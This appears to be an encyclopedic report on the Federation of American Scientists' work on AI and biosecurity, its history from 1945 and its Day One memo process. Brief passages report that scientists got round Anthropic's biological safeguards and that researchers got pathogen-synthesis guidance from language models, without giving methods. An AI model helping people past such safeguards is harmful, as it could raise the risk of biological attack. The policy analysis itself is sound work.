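# The Federation of American Scientists' policy work on AI and biosecurity

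## The organisation and the biological risks from AI

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonprofit policy organisation in Washington, D.C. Scientists alarmed by the atomic bomb founded it in 1945, and it now develops proposals on science and technology and promotes them to the United States government. Some of those proposals concern biosecurity, or protection against the deliberate or accidental spread of dangerous organisms and toxins, and several address how artificial intelligence (AI) affects it. FAS has no regulatory power and must persuade officials and legislators to act, so its memos on AI and biology usually target a particular agency, and often a particular clause of an executive order.

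FAS took in $29.4 million and spent $27.2 million in the year to June 2024, after taking in $11.5 million the year before, according to the tax data on ProPublica's *Federation Of American Scientists* page. When staff ratified their first union contract in 2026, IAM, the machinists' union, counted 25 members at FAS, not including anyone outside the bargaining unit. Press releases from the Federation of American Scientists (2026) identify Daniel Correa as chief executive and Jedidah Isler, an astrophysicist, as chief science officer. Gilman Louie, a technology investor who has chaired the board since 2009, hands over to Kumar Garg as interim chair in January 2027. Correa, Isler and Garg all once worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which FAS's biosecurity authors often address. Two teams share the work on AI and biology. Emerging Technology covers AI policy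 in general. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Publication Archive*, in October 2026 it announced a group of AI safety fellows, drawn from 3,700 applicants, whose subjects include biosecurity. Global Risk works on threats that could cripple or destroy humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and biological attack, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* page.

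### Two kinds of model

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so becomes able to answer questions, write computer code and operate other software. Developers build these models for general use, but the training text includes biology textbooks, research papers and laboratory protocols. The worry is that someone with little training could ask a model to find the relevant papers, explain them, plan the work and diagnose a failed experiment, which is help that once required a specialist.

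Researchers use the term "uplift" for the increase in a person's ability to do a biological task with an AI system rather than without one. A model that reproduces a published protocol gives little uplift to someone who could have found it with a search engine. Even a model that can provide extensive biological information may do little for a novice who lacks the manual skill to carry out the steps.

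Biological design tools are systems trained on biological data that can help design new proteins or other biological agents. Samuel Curtis of The Future Society gave this definition in *Bio x AI*, the Federation of American Scientists' collection of memos by outside experts, which followed President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Other memos in the collection use "biodesign tool" or "AI-enabled biological tool" for much the same thing. These tools learn from genetic sequences and protein structures, whereas language models learn mostly from prose. The best-known related program is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Some design tools propose new proteins with a chosen function, or new viral vectors, which are viruses adapted to carry genes into cells.

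With design tools, the concern is more about extending what a capable person or a state programme can do than about helping novices. Oliver Crook, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford who contributed to the collection, noted that AI-enabled biology still took considerable expertise, computing power and data. The dangers Curtis listed were pathogens that spread more easily or cause worse disease than known ones, agents aimed at particular populations, and sequences that evade DNA suppliers' checks.

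The two risks can also compound. Curtis noted that a language model could help someone find and interpret the information needed to misuse a design tool, and that models able to operate software could run the tool for them. He cited early experiments on language models alone. A RAND Corporation group found that the models could offer guidance that might assist a biological attack, and an MIT group used them to obtain instructions for synthesising a potentially pandemic pathogen. These findings do not show how much the models would add to an attacker's abilities, since some of the same guidance may be available elsewhere. Experts still disagree about how large the risk is.

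Contributors to the same Federation of American Scientists collection also disagreed about who makes design tools. Shrestha Rath, a biosecurity researcher, wrote that development was concentrated among a few well-resourced academic laboratories and companies, and argued that the government should act while this was still the case. Curtis described a scattered international community, citing Rosetta, a popular software suite that more than 100 principal investigators on five continents use and develop. If Rath is right, officials can reach most of the field by talking to a few developers. If Curtis is right, rules that bind only American developers would miss much of the field, and tight restrictions on access would hurt the researchers who maintain the tools.

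AI tools for biology are hard to restrict because the same capability is often both useful and dangerous. Legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause harm is called dual-use research. Richard Moulange and Sophie Rose of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gave the example of a tool that predicts which viral mutations make a vaccine work better. Such a tool can very likely also identify the mutations that let a virus escape the vaccine, so removing the dangerous ability would remove the useful one too. Users' intent is also hard to judge from the outside. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing by the research arm of Congress, recounts a September 2026 report in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described working scientists getting round its biological safeguards. Anthropic did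 not assert that they meant any harm.

### From a design to an organism

Both kinds of model produce information. A design for a protein or a virus is a string of letters in a file and cannot infect anyone. To turn it into something dangerous, a person has to obtain the DNA or RNA, usually by ordering it from a company that synthesises genetic material or by printing it on a benchtop machine. They then have to assemble the pieces, get them working in a cell or a virus, grow the result and test whether it behaves as the model predicted, which it often does not. The Congressional Research Service stresses that nobody can tell whether an AI-generated design is useful or dangerous in practice until someone has made and evaluated it.

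Biosecurity specialists therefore pay close attention to what Tessa Alexanian, another FAS author, called the digital-to-physical transition. Policymakers can intervene at three points around it, and different people control each one.

Developers can test a model before release, train it to refuse certain requests, limit who may use it and keep logs. These measures apply before any design exists, but they become weaker once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can then recall the copies or monitor how people use them.

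DNA suppliers control the material. Synthesis screening checks what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. The traditional method compares the order with databases of known sequences. Rath reported, citing industry experts, that a small but concerning share of orders already bore little or no resemblance to anything in the widely used databases. A design tool that produces new sequences with existing functions would add to that share and make the comparison less reliable.

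Existing biosafety rules assume that laboratory staff know their colleagues and see what is on the bench, which is true of most laboratories. Automated laboratories, where software runs the equipment, weaken that assumption in two ways. A cloud lab takes instructions from remote customers, some of whom might be unable to buy or program the equipment themselves. A self-driving lab lets an AI system choose and run a series of experiments, and Alexanian worried that it might produce something dangerous with nobody watching, such as a viral vector that regains the ability to spread.

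A check at one point can catch what another missed, but rules written for one do not carry over to the next. Testing an AI model takes different skills from vetting a DNA order, and the businesses involved answer to different agencies or to none. For example, the White House's screening policy of November 2026 puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of design tools.

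### The federal bodies

No single American agency is responsible for all of this. FAS and its authors direct their proposals to several, with quite different powers:

- OSTP leads much federal science and biosecurity policy. It coordinates the agencies and writes policies that apply across the government, which reach researchers mainly as conditions on federal funding.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and test methods, including those for DNA screening.
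- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, is the government's main civilian body for testing AI models.
- The Department of Health and Human Services funds biomedical research through the National Institutes of Health and can attach safety conditions to its grants. One of its offices also issued the voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers.
- The Department of Energy runs national laboratories whose staff often evaluate technologies with chemical, biological or nuclear implications, and it can put that expertise to work on AI models.
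- The Department of Homeland Security assesses threats and can fund research into reducing them.
- The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a bipartisan body that published its final report in April 2025, advises Congress. It can recommend laws and has no power to make or enforce them.
- Congress can write duties into law with penalties attached, create or reorganise agencies, and provide the money.

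Much of what the executive branch can do here depends on funding. An agency that pays for research can tell its grantees which DNA suppliers to use, but it has much less power over private companies that take no federal money, including many AI model developers.

### Two executive orders

Two executive orders set the context for most of FAS's proposals on the biological risks from AI. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue one, and a later president can cancel it, without a vote in Congress.

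President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI, in October 2023. It called for evaluations of whether AI models could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for recommendations on reducing any such risk. Section 4.1(b) set a 270-day deadline for developing evaluation tools. Moulange and Rose took the order to cover every kind of AI model, including design tools, and thought the deadline would be extremely hard to meet because there had been little progress anywhere on tests for design tools. Section 4.4(b) told OSTP to lead work on a framework for screening DNA synthesis, with standards and incentives to encourage suppliers to adopt it.

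The FAS memos in *Bio x AI* relied heavily on Executive Order 14110. Alexanian wanted screening of automated laboratories to complement section 4.4(b), Moulange and Rose wanted a government testing programme that would meet the requirements of section 4.1(b), and Rath addressed her recommendations to the Department of Energy and NIST as part of implementing section 4.4. This approach was sensible because it gave officials with deadlines a reason to read the memos, but it also tied the proposals to one president's order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the deadlines and assignments the memos had relied on.

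Some policies that agencies had already issued were still in place in May 2025, including a federal screening framework. That month, President Trump's Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", directed officials to replace the framework. It also directed OSTP to revise or replace the government's 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, which are pathogens that research has made more likely to cause a pandemic. The order dealt with biological research and did not bring back the evaluations of AI models that its predecessor had called for.

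The White House did not replace the research policy until July 2026, when it released its policy for "Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research". The new policy treats designing an agent on a computer differently from making it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy applies when researchers plan to create or modify an agent that began as a computer design and that meets the definition of dangerous gain of function, which roughly means that the work would give the agent hazardous new or stronger properties. Purely computational research is not prohibited, even when it involves building models that could design novel biological agents, unless an entity of concern, such as a listed country, is involved.

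Federal law leaves the same gap. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of November 2026, Congress had enacted no law giving any federal body broad authority to regulate AI, either in general or in the biological sciences. There was also no single overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity. The enforceable legal penalties in this area came from the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain agents and toxins. The working rules for AI models came largely from the companies that develop them. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 on how it assesses and reduces biological and other severe risks from its models. A month later, Anthropic proposed that governments require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency.

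## From the atomic scientists to biological weapons policy

In 1945, too, some of the people asking Congress to regulate a dangerous technology had built it. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to make the atomic bomb, relied on mostly young scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and other sites. A few had tried to influence policy before Hiroshima. In June 1945 a Chicago group under the physicist James Franck argued against using the bomb without warning and said that only international control could prevent an arms race, but the government took little notice.

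After the bombings, scientists at each site formed their own association. The Los Alamos group dates from 30 August 1945 and the Chicago group from September, according to the University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the atomic scientists of Chicago records 1943-1955* (2007). For about two months they said little in public, because the War Department had asked them not to. They broke their silence over a bill that reached Congress on 3 October, according to *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), an honours thesis that draws on the standard history of the movement. By 31 October, scientists from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, but FAS dates the founding to November. The group took its present name in January 1946.

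The founders were mainly working scientists in their twenties and thirties. J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who already advised the government, stayed out of the movement. Drueding attributes much of its energy to frustration with these senior figures, who trusted the military more than the younger scientists did.

### The campaign for civilian control

The War Department had drafted the May–Johnson bill, named after its sponsors. It would have created a part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy, and military officers could have held both posts. The commission would have had custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information. Anyone who passed on secrets with intent to endanger American interests could have faced 30 years in prison. The scientists also objected that the bill neglected peaceful uses and left no room for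 an international agreement. Many of them saw the bill as a military takeover. Drueding disagrees, pointing out that it neither required nor barred officers in the top posts.

The House committee initially held one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard only from supporters. At about the same time the physicist Leo Szilard brought copies of the bill to Chicago, where the local association met that evening. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram endorsing the bill, which angered many scientists instead of reassuring them. By 15 October several of these scientists were working from a Washington hotel and calling on members of Congress. The committee added a second day of hearings on 18 October, at which Szilard and the Los Alamos physicist Herbert Anderson testified. The protests continued even after the committee softened the text. President Truman's administration began withdrawing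 its support in November, and the Senate never took the bill up.

The scientists then helped shape its replacement. A Senate committee led by Brien McMahon and advised by the physicist Edward Condon spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics from them, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. McMahon's bill set up a full-time civilian commission, gave it control of fissionable material and let later international agreements override the law. The scientists supported the bill and asked for a few changes.

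The scientists had more trouble keeping the bill intact. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and letters supporting the bill dwindled almost overnight. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board with the right to examine everything before the commission. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington, won General Eisenhower's support and reworked the amendment with Vandenberg to limit the board to military applications. Some of Hogness's colleagues thought he could have obtained more, but they did not actively oppose the compromise. The House later added 71 amendments. A joint committee removed most of the substantive ones, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. The act put civilians in charge, but it also allowed the death penalty for deliberately leaking secrets and gave the FBI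 wide powers.

The League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations and other large groups also campaigned for civilian control. In February 1946 FAS's chairman, William Higinbotham, asked the advertising industry to help reach a mass audience (Smithsonian Magazine, 2023). Nobody can say exactly how much FAS contributed to the result, but the evidence that it had influence is unusually good. The committee reopened its hearings after the scientists protested, and a scientist helped to rewrite a contested clause.

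### Advocacy in the Cold War

The founders cared most about international control, but they failed to achieve it. United Nations talks were deadlocked by the spring of 1948. The founders' technical work on the subject still set a pattern. From November 1945, scientists in Washington studied whether inspectors could detect each stage of making a bomb, and in January 1946 a War Department committee that included several of them took over the studies. FAS's biologists later took a similar approach to biological weapons.

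FAS says it had nearly 2,500 members by 1948. But scientists with left-wing connections were starting to lose the security clearances their jobs required, and Condon had to defend himself before the House Committee on Un-American Activities. Drueding considers the movement essentially finished by 1950 and writes that its leaders had begun telling members to separate political opinions from scientific facts.

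FAS itself survived and kept publishing a newsletter. *A-E Bill Recommitted* (Federation of American Scientists, 1954), the August issue, followed a bill to amend the McMahon Act through both houses and explained what it would change, including the exchange of information with allies. According to the masthead, the contents were not official FAS policy unless the text said so. The newsletter was useful to members who wanted to follow atomic legislation, but by 1969 the organisation had a budget of about $7,000 and depended mostly on volunteers.

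Jeremy Stone, a mathematician who had turned to arms control, became president of FAS in 1970 and stayed for 30 years. He was its first full-time employee in more than two decades, according to his obituary in the Valley News. Stone had argued since the 1960s that missile defences would drive both superpowers to build more offensive weapons, and had taken the idea to Moscow. His argument helped shape the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. At FAS he testified before Congress, wrote newspaper articles and produced a monthly newsletter, at first doing nearly all the work alone. As many as 57 Nobel laureates lent their names as public supporters.

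By the mid-1980s Stone had also shifted FAS's expert work away from famous scientists and towards paid analysts. Steven Aftergood, who arrived in 1989, recalled in an FAS obituary that Stone hired "scruffy young individuals of no particular academic pedigree" and gave them subjects such as missile defence, arms sales and government secrecy. They earned their standing by learning a subject in detail and publishing what they found. Aftergood ran a project on government secrecy from 1991 to 2021 that released official documents, and Hans Kristensen's team became known for its estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals. FAS remained small, with revenue of about $1.5 million in 2017.

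FAS depended so much on individuals that it also suffered from their mistakes. In his 1999 memoir, Stone suggested that Philip Morrison, a Manhattan Project physicist and one of FAS's founders, had spied for the Soviet Union. The evidence was flimsy, and Morrison rebutted it. Aftergood, an admirer of Stone, called the allegation false.

### Verifying the ban on biological weapons

FAS's main biological work before AI concerned the Biological Weapons Convention. This 1972 treaty bans developing or possessing biological weapons but provides no means of checking that countries comply. Checking is difficult because legitimate laboratories also handle dangerous organisms.

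In 1989 FAS set up a working group of scientists and diplomats to look for a solution. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, a molecular biologist at the State University of New York at Purchase, co-founded the group and chaired it from 1991 to 2005, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The group's first large report was *Proposals for the Third Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (1990), written for the 1991 meeting where member countries would review the treaty. Scientists, academics, company representatives and policymakers from several countries commented on the drafts.

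Some of the proposals needed only a decision at the conference. Countries would confirm that the ban covered newly created agents, declare every facility doing work directly related to the treaty, and set up a permanent body to oversee it between reviews. The rest were for a verification protocol, a binding addition that countries would have to negotiate. It would require:

- containment standards for laboratories;
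- a ban on releasing certain agents in the open air;
- annual declarations of relevant facilities and activities;
- inspections of declared facilities, routine monitoring, and "challenge" inspections, in which one country can demand a check on another.

The treaty's members took up much of this agenda in negotiations. In 1991 they commissioned a study of whether verification was feasible. An expert group called VEREX examined 21 possible measures and reported favourably in 1993. A special conference then told a new body to draft a protocol. The FAS working group kept contributing, and in 1995 it published a paper on a legally binding compliance system, with Marie Chevrier as principal author.

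The events that followed fit the 1990 proposals well, but this does not show that the proposals caused them. Rosenberg (2001), in *U.S. Stalls BWC Protocol Negotiations*, traced the 1991 study to continuing concerns about treaty violations and did not mention her own group. The Women's Media Center's profile of her calls the group "the first voice" for strengthening the treaty as the Cold War ended. That may be true, but such profiles usually favor their subjects.

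By 2001 the talks were failing, and Rosenberg blamed the US government. She accepted that biological weapons are hard to verify, but she thought inspectors could deter cheating without being very intrusive, and that safeguards could protect military and commercial secrets. In her view, the Clinton administration had left the matter to mid-level officials and had done little to recruit the biotechnology industry, whereas chemical companies had helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention. She expected the new Bush administration to reject any text, and later that year it rejected the protocol, along with the detailed verification system that the group had helped develop over more than a decade.

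### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and made 17 ill. Rosenberg began collecting evidence of where the spores came from and published it on the FAS website. Internet Scout's *Anthrax Taken from a US Government Lab?* (2001) described her paper on 9 December, although *Salon* later dated her first memos to January 2002. *A Compilation of Evidence and Comments* (Rosenberg, 2001), revised on 10 December, concluded that the anthrax, or the information and materials to make it, came from an American government programme, partly because every sample matched the Ames strain. She traced that strain to laboratories including the Army's at Fort Detrick.

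By February 2002 she also believed that the FBI was deliberately moving slowly, probably for political reasons. On 13 June she sent a memo to a mailing list describing a suspect who had anthrax experience, an up-to-date vaccination, a recent setback at work and access to USAMRIID, the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick. She told Salon's *Bio-sleuth or crackpot?* (2002) that she kept the memo off the FAS site because it had become "a little too specific". It named nobody, and she wrote that it might fit as many as ten people. Salon judged that people following the case could have taken it to mean Steven Hatfill, a bioweapons researcher whose flat the FBI searched that month.

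Hatfill accused Rosenberg of leading a vendetta. Citing a local newspaper, he said she had discussed him as a suspect with FBI agents and Senate staff. She denied ever naming him and said the FBI had exposed him by alerting the press to the search. She admitted that some of her early ideas rested on "scanty information". Martin Hugh-Jones, a leading anthrax expert, called her "a sound lady". Richard Spertzel, a former United Nations weapons inspector who thought the anthrax was Iraqi, said Hatfill was "being crucified".

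The government settled Hatfill's lawsuit in June 2008 without admitting it had broken the law. It paid $2.825 million and bought an annuity worth $150,000 a year, according to the Justice Department's *Statement of Brian Roehrkasse* (2008). In August it said that Hatfill had no part in the attacks, UPI (2008) reported. By then investigators' main suspect was Bruce Ivins, a USAMRIID anthrax researcher. He had died of an overdose in July before prosecutors could charge him. The Justice Department closed the case, concluding that Ivins had acted alone. A National Research Council panel later found the science consistent with that conclusion "but not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011).

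If the official finding is correct, Rosenberg was right that the source was an American government laboratory. She had much less basis for profiling an individual, and her memos fed speculation that harmed a man the government later cleared. FAS could not easily distance itself. Its name appeared beside hers on her paper, and reporters continued to identify her by her FAS role when they covered claims she had deliberately kept off the FAS website. Her working group later moved to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

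### Dual-use research and pandemic pathogens

FAS's later biosecurity staff worked more on dual-use research. They produced teaching materials to help scientists recognise the risks in their own work. They also set up the Virtual Biosecurity Center, a website with news, a library and educational resources for researchers, health officials and police. This approach could reach people whom no treaty inspector would visit, but it relied on scientists' judgement and could not oblige anyone to change an experiment.

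Under Daniel Correa, FAS returned to binding rules. It joined more than 30 leaders in science, medicine and public health in writing to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on dual-use research. The letter, which FAS summarised in *FAS Joins Over 30 Biosecurity Leaders Supporting Proposed Recommendations*, concerned the federal rules on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and those on dual-use research.

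The signatories wanted the pandemic rules to depend more on what an experiment could produce than on how dangerous the starting organism was. A mild virus that researchers made more virulent and transmissible would then need review. They asked for explicit factors for weighing risks against benefits and a more open review process with protection against conflicts of interest. They wanted every federal agency to apply the rules, and they wanted the rules to cover research without federal funding, which existing policy largely did not. They also proposed adding pathogens and types of experiment to the dual-use policy, and hoped to avoid disrupting research that posed none of these risks.

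The government replaced both sets of rules with its 2024 policy. The letter had so many signatories that FAS's contribution is impossible to isolate. It shows how FAS's role had changed since 1990, when its own working group wrote the proposals.

### From members to outside authors

FAS presents all of this as one continuous story. Its *Our History* runs from the Manhattan Project to 2018, when FAS began what it calls "a new era of policy entrepreneurship", which means developing specific proposals and promoting them to officials. The Day One Project, which helps outside experts write policy memos, began before the 2020 election. Correa (2024), in *Renewing the Call for Bold Policy Ideas*, wrote that the project had FAS's "proud history" behind it.

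The Federation of American Scientists says that one of its founders' stated aims was to promote policies that would "secure the benefits of science to the general welfare", and its present programme easily fits that aim. In negotiating over the wording of an amendment, Hogness was doing what FAS now calls policy entrepreneurship.

But the organisation has changed. In 1990 it still had about 4,000 member scientists and an elected national council. It now depends on professional staff and authors recruited from outside, and Correa values people with "lived experience" of a problem as well as technical experts. The group that spent years on verification left, and authors from other institutions wrote many of the memos on AI and biology, so the current biological work does not simply continue what came before.

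FAS's relationship with government has changed too. Its founders distrusted the scientists who already had influence in government, whereas several of its present leaders are former OSTP staff. Their experience is useful for getting proposals adopted, but it makes them look more like Oppenheimer's circle of advisers than like the young scientists who opposed that circle.

In 1945, senators had good reason to listen to physicists from Los Alamos because hardly anyone else understood the bomb. Today, an FAS memo on AI and biology competes with advice from many other experts for an official's attention. FAS's main contribution is knowing which office can act on the memo's idea, and when.

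## How the Day One Project turns outside ideas into policy memos

The Day One Project and its policy memos were originally designed around timing. The memos are short documents that state a problem, name the agency or committee that should act, and set out what it should do. Daniel Correa joined the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 2019 to launch the project, according to *FAS Announces Selection of Daniel Correa to Serve as Chief Executive Officer*. The FAS page *Daniel Correa* describes a similar programme he led earlier at Stanford University, which recruited technical and policy experts to develop proposals for government.

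The Day One Project planned to offer 100 science and technology proposals to whoever won the 2020 election, ready for officials to start on when the new term began in January 2021. Since either party could win, Correa and his colleagues favoured ideas that both might support. The plan's reasoning resembles that of the political scientist John Kingdon, who noticed in the 1980s that "windows of opportunity" for changing policy tend to open after an election, during the annual budget process or in a crisis. Someone who already has a detailed solution can then move quickly. Erica Goldman of FAS described Kingdon's work in *Bring on the Policy Entrepreneurs*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

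FAS launched the project publicly in January 2020 with 15 ideas and an open call for more. Applicants answered only three questions: what the problem was, why it mattered and what they would do about it. Successful applicants would spend 45 days developing their proposals with veteran policy experts and could pitch them to policymakers at an event FAS planned for later in the year, according to Luminary Labs' *Today's policy, tomorrow's reality*.

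FAS also consulted people who had served in government. Its 2021 *About the Day One Project* reports that more than 250 veteran policymakers had joined its workshops over the previous year. The discussions were off the record so participants could speak candidly about past failures and about which posts a new leadership team most needed to fill.

In January 2021 FAS's president, Ali Nouri, left to join the Biden administration. Correa became acting president and, later that year, chief executive. The Day One Project, which he had founded, was then two years old, and his method became one of FAS's main ways of working on AI and biology.

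FAS repeated the exercise for the next election. Correa announced Day One 2025 in March 2024 with four priority areas, one of which covered AI, nuclear conflict and emerging biological risks. FAS's *Day One 2025* (2024) page lists 30 memos. Eight came out after the January 2025 inauguration, too late for the first day but possibly still useful to new officials.

### From an idea to a memo

Outside experts can submit an idea at any time through the open call, or they can wait for a programme on their subject. A policy sprint starts with a call for proposals on one subject, and FAS staff then spend several weeks developing the chosen ideas with the people who submitted them. An accelerator adds more teaching. In some, participants have spent nine weeks learning how federal policymaking works and testing ideas on one another and on experienced policymakers.

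For the open call, applicants describe their idea in no more than 350 words and add a few sentences on the challenge, the opportunity and the plan of action. The Day One Project's *Democratizing the policymaking process* lists what FAS needs from them:

- the basic idea, with supporting research or data;
- the problem it would solve;
- the reason to act now;
- the "customer", meaning whoever would have to act, and the steps they should take;
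- what would become possible if the idea worked.

Many memos include a cost estimate, though cost is not on the list. *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, has the usual layout: a summary, a section on the challenge and opportunity, and a plan of action with numbered recommendations. The executive order set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and the memo proposes that independent research centres carry them out. Its rough cost estimate is $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

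FAS staff choose among the entries, which they reviewed every two weeks in early 2025 and later once a month. They then exchange drafts with the successful authors, who can expect to spend 10 to 15 hours on a memo over a couple of months. Sprints can involve more contact. For an earlier one on the bioeconomy, FAS offered authors virtual whiteboard sessions and expected several hours of work a week, according to its *Bioeconomy Policy Development Sprint*. FAS does not publish memos that arrive already finished. Its *Turning big ideas into real-world impact* requires every author to take part in one of its memo-writing programmes.

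For some years FAS told authors to keep a memo to two or three pages and under 1,000 words. Most people could read that in about four minutes, but FAS lists reading times of five to 29 minutes for the 30 Day One 2025 memos, most of them between six and 12. FAS now asks only for a "concise" proposal.

Short memos suit busy officials but leave little room for the case against a proposal. FAS answers that a memo should give decision-makers what they need to act, and that authors can link to longer research. But a memo written to persuade an official will tend to treat the proposal's drawbacks briefly, whatever its length. The memo on Executive Order 14409, which takes 13 minutes to read, accepts that bringing in outside assessors would slow the process, but asserts that the benefits "far outweigh" this without estimating the delay.

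After publication, FAS puts authors in touch with people who could carry out the idea. It also teaches them to identify who can change a policy and encourages them to meet those people. In 2021, for example, the engineer Lauren Shum wrote a memo on lead pollution from small aircraft and then took it to officials at the Environmental Protection Agency. Some programmes end with a public event. In a technology accelerator that began in March 2021, more than 30 authors developed 18 proposals. FAS presented five of the proposals at the closing showcase, where the Commerce Department's acting general counsel also spoke.

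By March 2024, FAS had run 18 accelerators since its first batch of memos. These had 183 participants and produced 132 more memos and recommendations, about seven per accelerator. Around the same time, Goldman put the total number of published memos at more than 300. If both counts are right, more than half of the memos came from the first batch or from outside the accelerators.

### What authors have at stake

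Kingdon defined policy entrepreneurs by their willingness to invest their time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in the hope of a future return. Day One authors can invest much less. They can publish a memo after 15 hours of work, and they still have their main careers if the proposal fails or if an agency adopts it and it does harm. They therefore have less reason than a career official to consider whether an agency could carry out the plan, so FAS staff have to do much of that thinking for them.

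FAS deliberately makes it easy for outside experts to take part. Goldman argued that policy entrepreneurship is a set of skills that people can learn fairly easily, and that teaching them widely would bring new people and ideas into policymaking. Two readers developed the point in *“Ghosts” Making the World a Better Place*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A Monash University professor who has studied policy entrepreneurs since the 1990s accepted that experts might worry about what they would have to give up, but thought the same skills would make them better at their main jobs. The director of the Aspen Institute's Tech Policy Hub, which works with FAS, pointed out that a biochemist who wants to reform the pharmaceutical industry is unlikely to move to Washington to build a network.

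These are good reasons to make it easy for scientists to participate, but they do not make authors answerable for the results. Goldman herself wrote that policy entrepreneurs need "decades of cultivation and scaffolding", which a course lasting a few weeks cannot provide.

### The Bio x AI sprint

FAS opened its sprint on AI and biology on 8 August 2023. It wanted to influence the NSCEB, the commission advising Congress on biotechnology, which was due to produce an interim report by the end of the year. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Governance of AI in Bio*, staff argued that Congress had concentrated on the social effects of AI, such as disinformation, and had few solutions for risks specific to biology. They asked for ideas on several questions:

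- how to oversee biological AI tools without holding back research;
- how else to reduce misuse;
- how to give scientists the data to train models while limiting misuse of that data;
- how to use AI to improve biosecurity;
- how to prevent the misuse of automated laboratories.

The call was open to experts in AI or biology at universities, companies and other non-governmental organisations. Entries were limited to 350 words, and applicants could link to their research but not submit a full report or academic paper instead. According to FAS's *Bio x AI Policy Development Sprint* (2023), staff welcomed creativity and wanted specific ideas that the federal government could act on and that gave both parties a chance to cooperate. FAS promised not to publish information about specific tools or vulnerabilities that might help someone misuse them, so authors had to describe some of the dangers in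 general terms.

FAS told applicants to expect three to five group meetings to discuss the field, refine their ideas and perhaps come up with new ones. Each would then write one to one and a half pages, and the meetings and writing together would take 15 to 20 hours over two months. FAS chose six ideas through what it called a competitive process, and staff worked on them with the authors for seven weeks. Most of the finished memos were longer than a page and a half.

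The sprint was meant for a commission that could only advise Congress. Its main audience changed when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, six weeks before publication. All six memos mention the order, and they are aimed largely at agencies that had instructions and deadlines from the president.

FAS published the collection on 12 December 2023, with an introduction by Nazish Jeffery. Its press release, *The Biorevolution is Underway* (2023), announced five recommendations, but the collection contains six. The introduction mentions six promising ideas but describes only the five on biosecurity, which cover the oversight and testing of biological design tools, shared computing for the people who develop them, DNA screening and automated laboratories. World Pharma Today's *American Scientist Federation Addresses AI Biosecurity Risks* lists the same five. The memo left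 out is Jennifer Clarke's, on farming. The most likely explanation is that FAS counted only the memos that fitted its biosecurity theme, although it may also have added Clarke's later.

### An Agriculture Department office for AI

Clarke wanted Congress to create an office in the US Department of Agriculture to coordinate and oversee AI in farming and agricultural research. Companies were selling farmers AI tools to monitor soil, control pests and improve yields, often without independent checks that the tools worked. Bad advice could cost farmers money and discourage them from using AI at all.

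Clarke also worried that if most farmers relied on a few platforms, a cyberattack on one platform could do widespread damage. The memo cited two cyberattacks from 2021, one on the meat processor JBS and the other on NEW Cooperative, which supplies feed grain for 11 million farm animals.

The office would cost $5 million a year for five years. It would take direction from an advisory body that included equipment makers, farm groups, universities and other government agencies. This body could recommend rules on data sharing and independent testing. Farmers might receive rebates for buying equipment with validated AI. Clarke proposed another $20 million a year for land-grant universities, the public universities with a historic mission in agriculture, to train people in both AI and farming.

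Clarke argued that "food security is biosecurity", using the term much more broadly than the other five memos, which are about people using AI to make dangerous organisms. The memo makes a reasonable case that farming needs independent tests of AI, but it does not compare creating a new office with giving the work to an existing part of the department. A decision-maker would want that comparison before asking Congress for $25 million.

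### How open was the call?

FAS said it was "crowdsourcing" policy input. Anyone with relevant expertise could enter, but FAS chose the subject, the questions, the criteria and the winners. Its preference for bipartisan ideas also discouraged proposals that only one party would support, even good ones. FAS did not give the number of entries in either the call or the collection, so it is hard to judge how competitive the selection was.

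The people FAS chose were also fairly closely connected. Three of the seven, Richard Moulange, Tessa Alexanian and Samuel Curtis, had co-written *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023), a five-author paper dated 30 November 2023, less than two weeks before FAS published the memos. Each of the three contributed to a different memo, so an official who read those memos as independent views would have overestimated how many separate groups had reached them. One notice of the call, *Bio x AI policy call for ideas*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many users already worry about pandemics and advanced AI. It is not clear whether any of the seven found the sprint that way.

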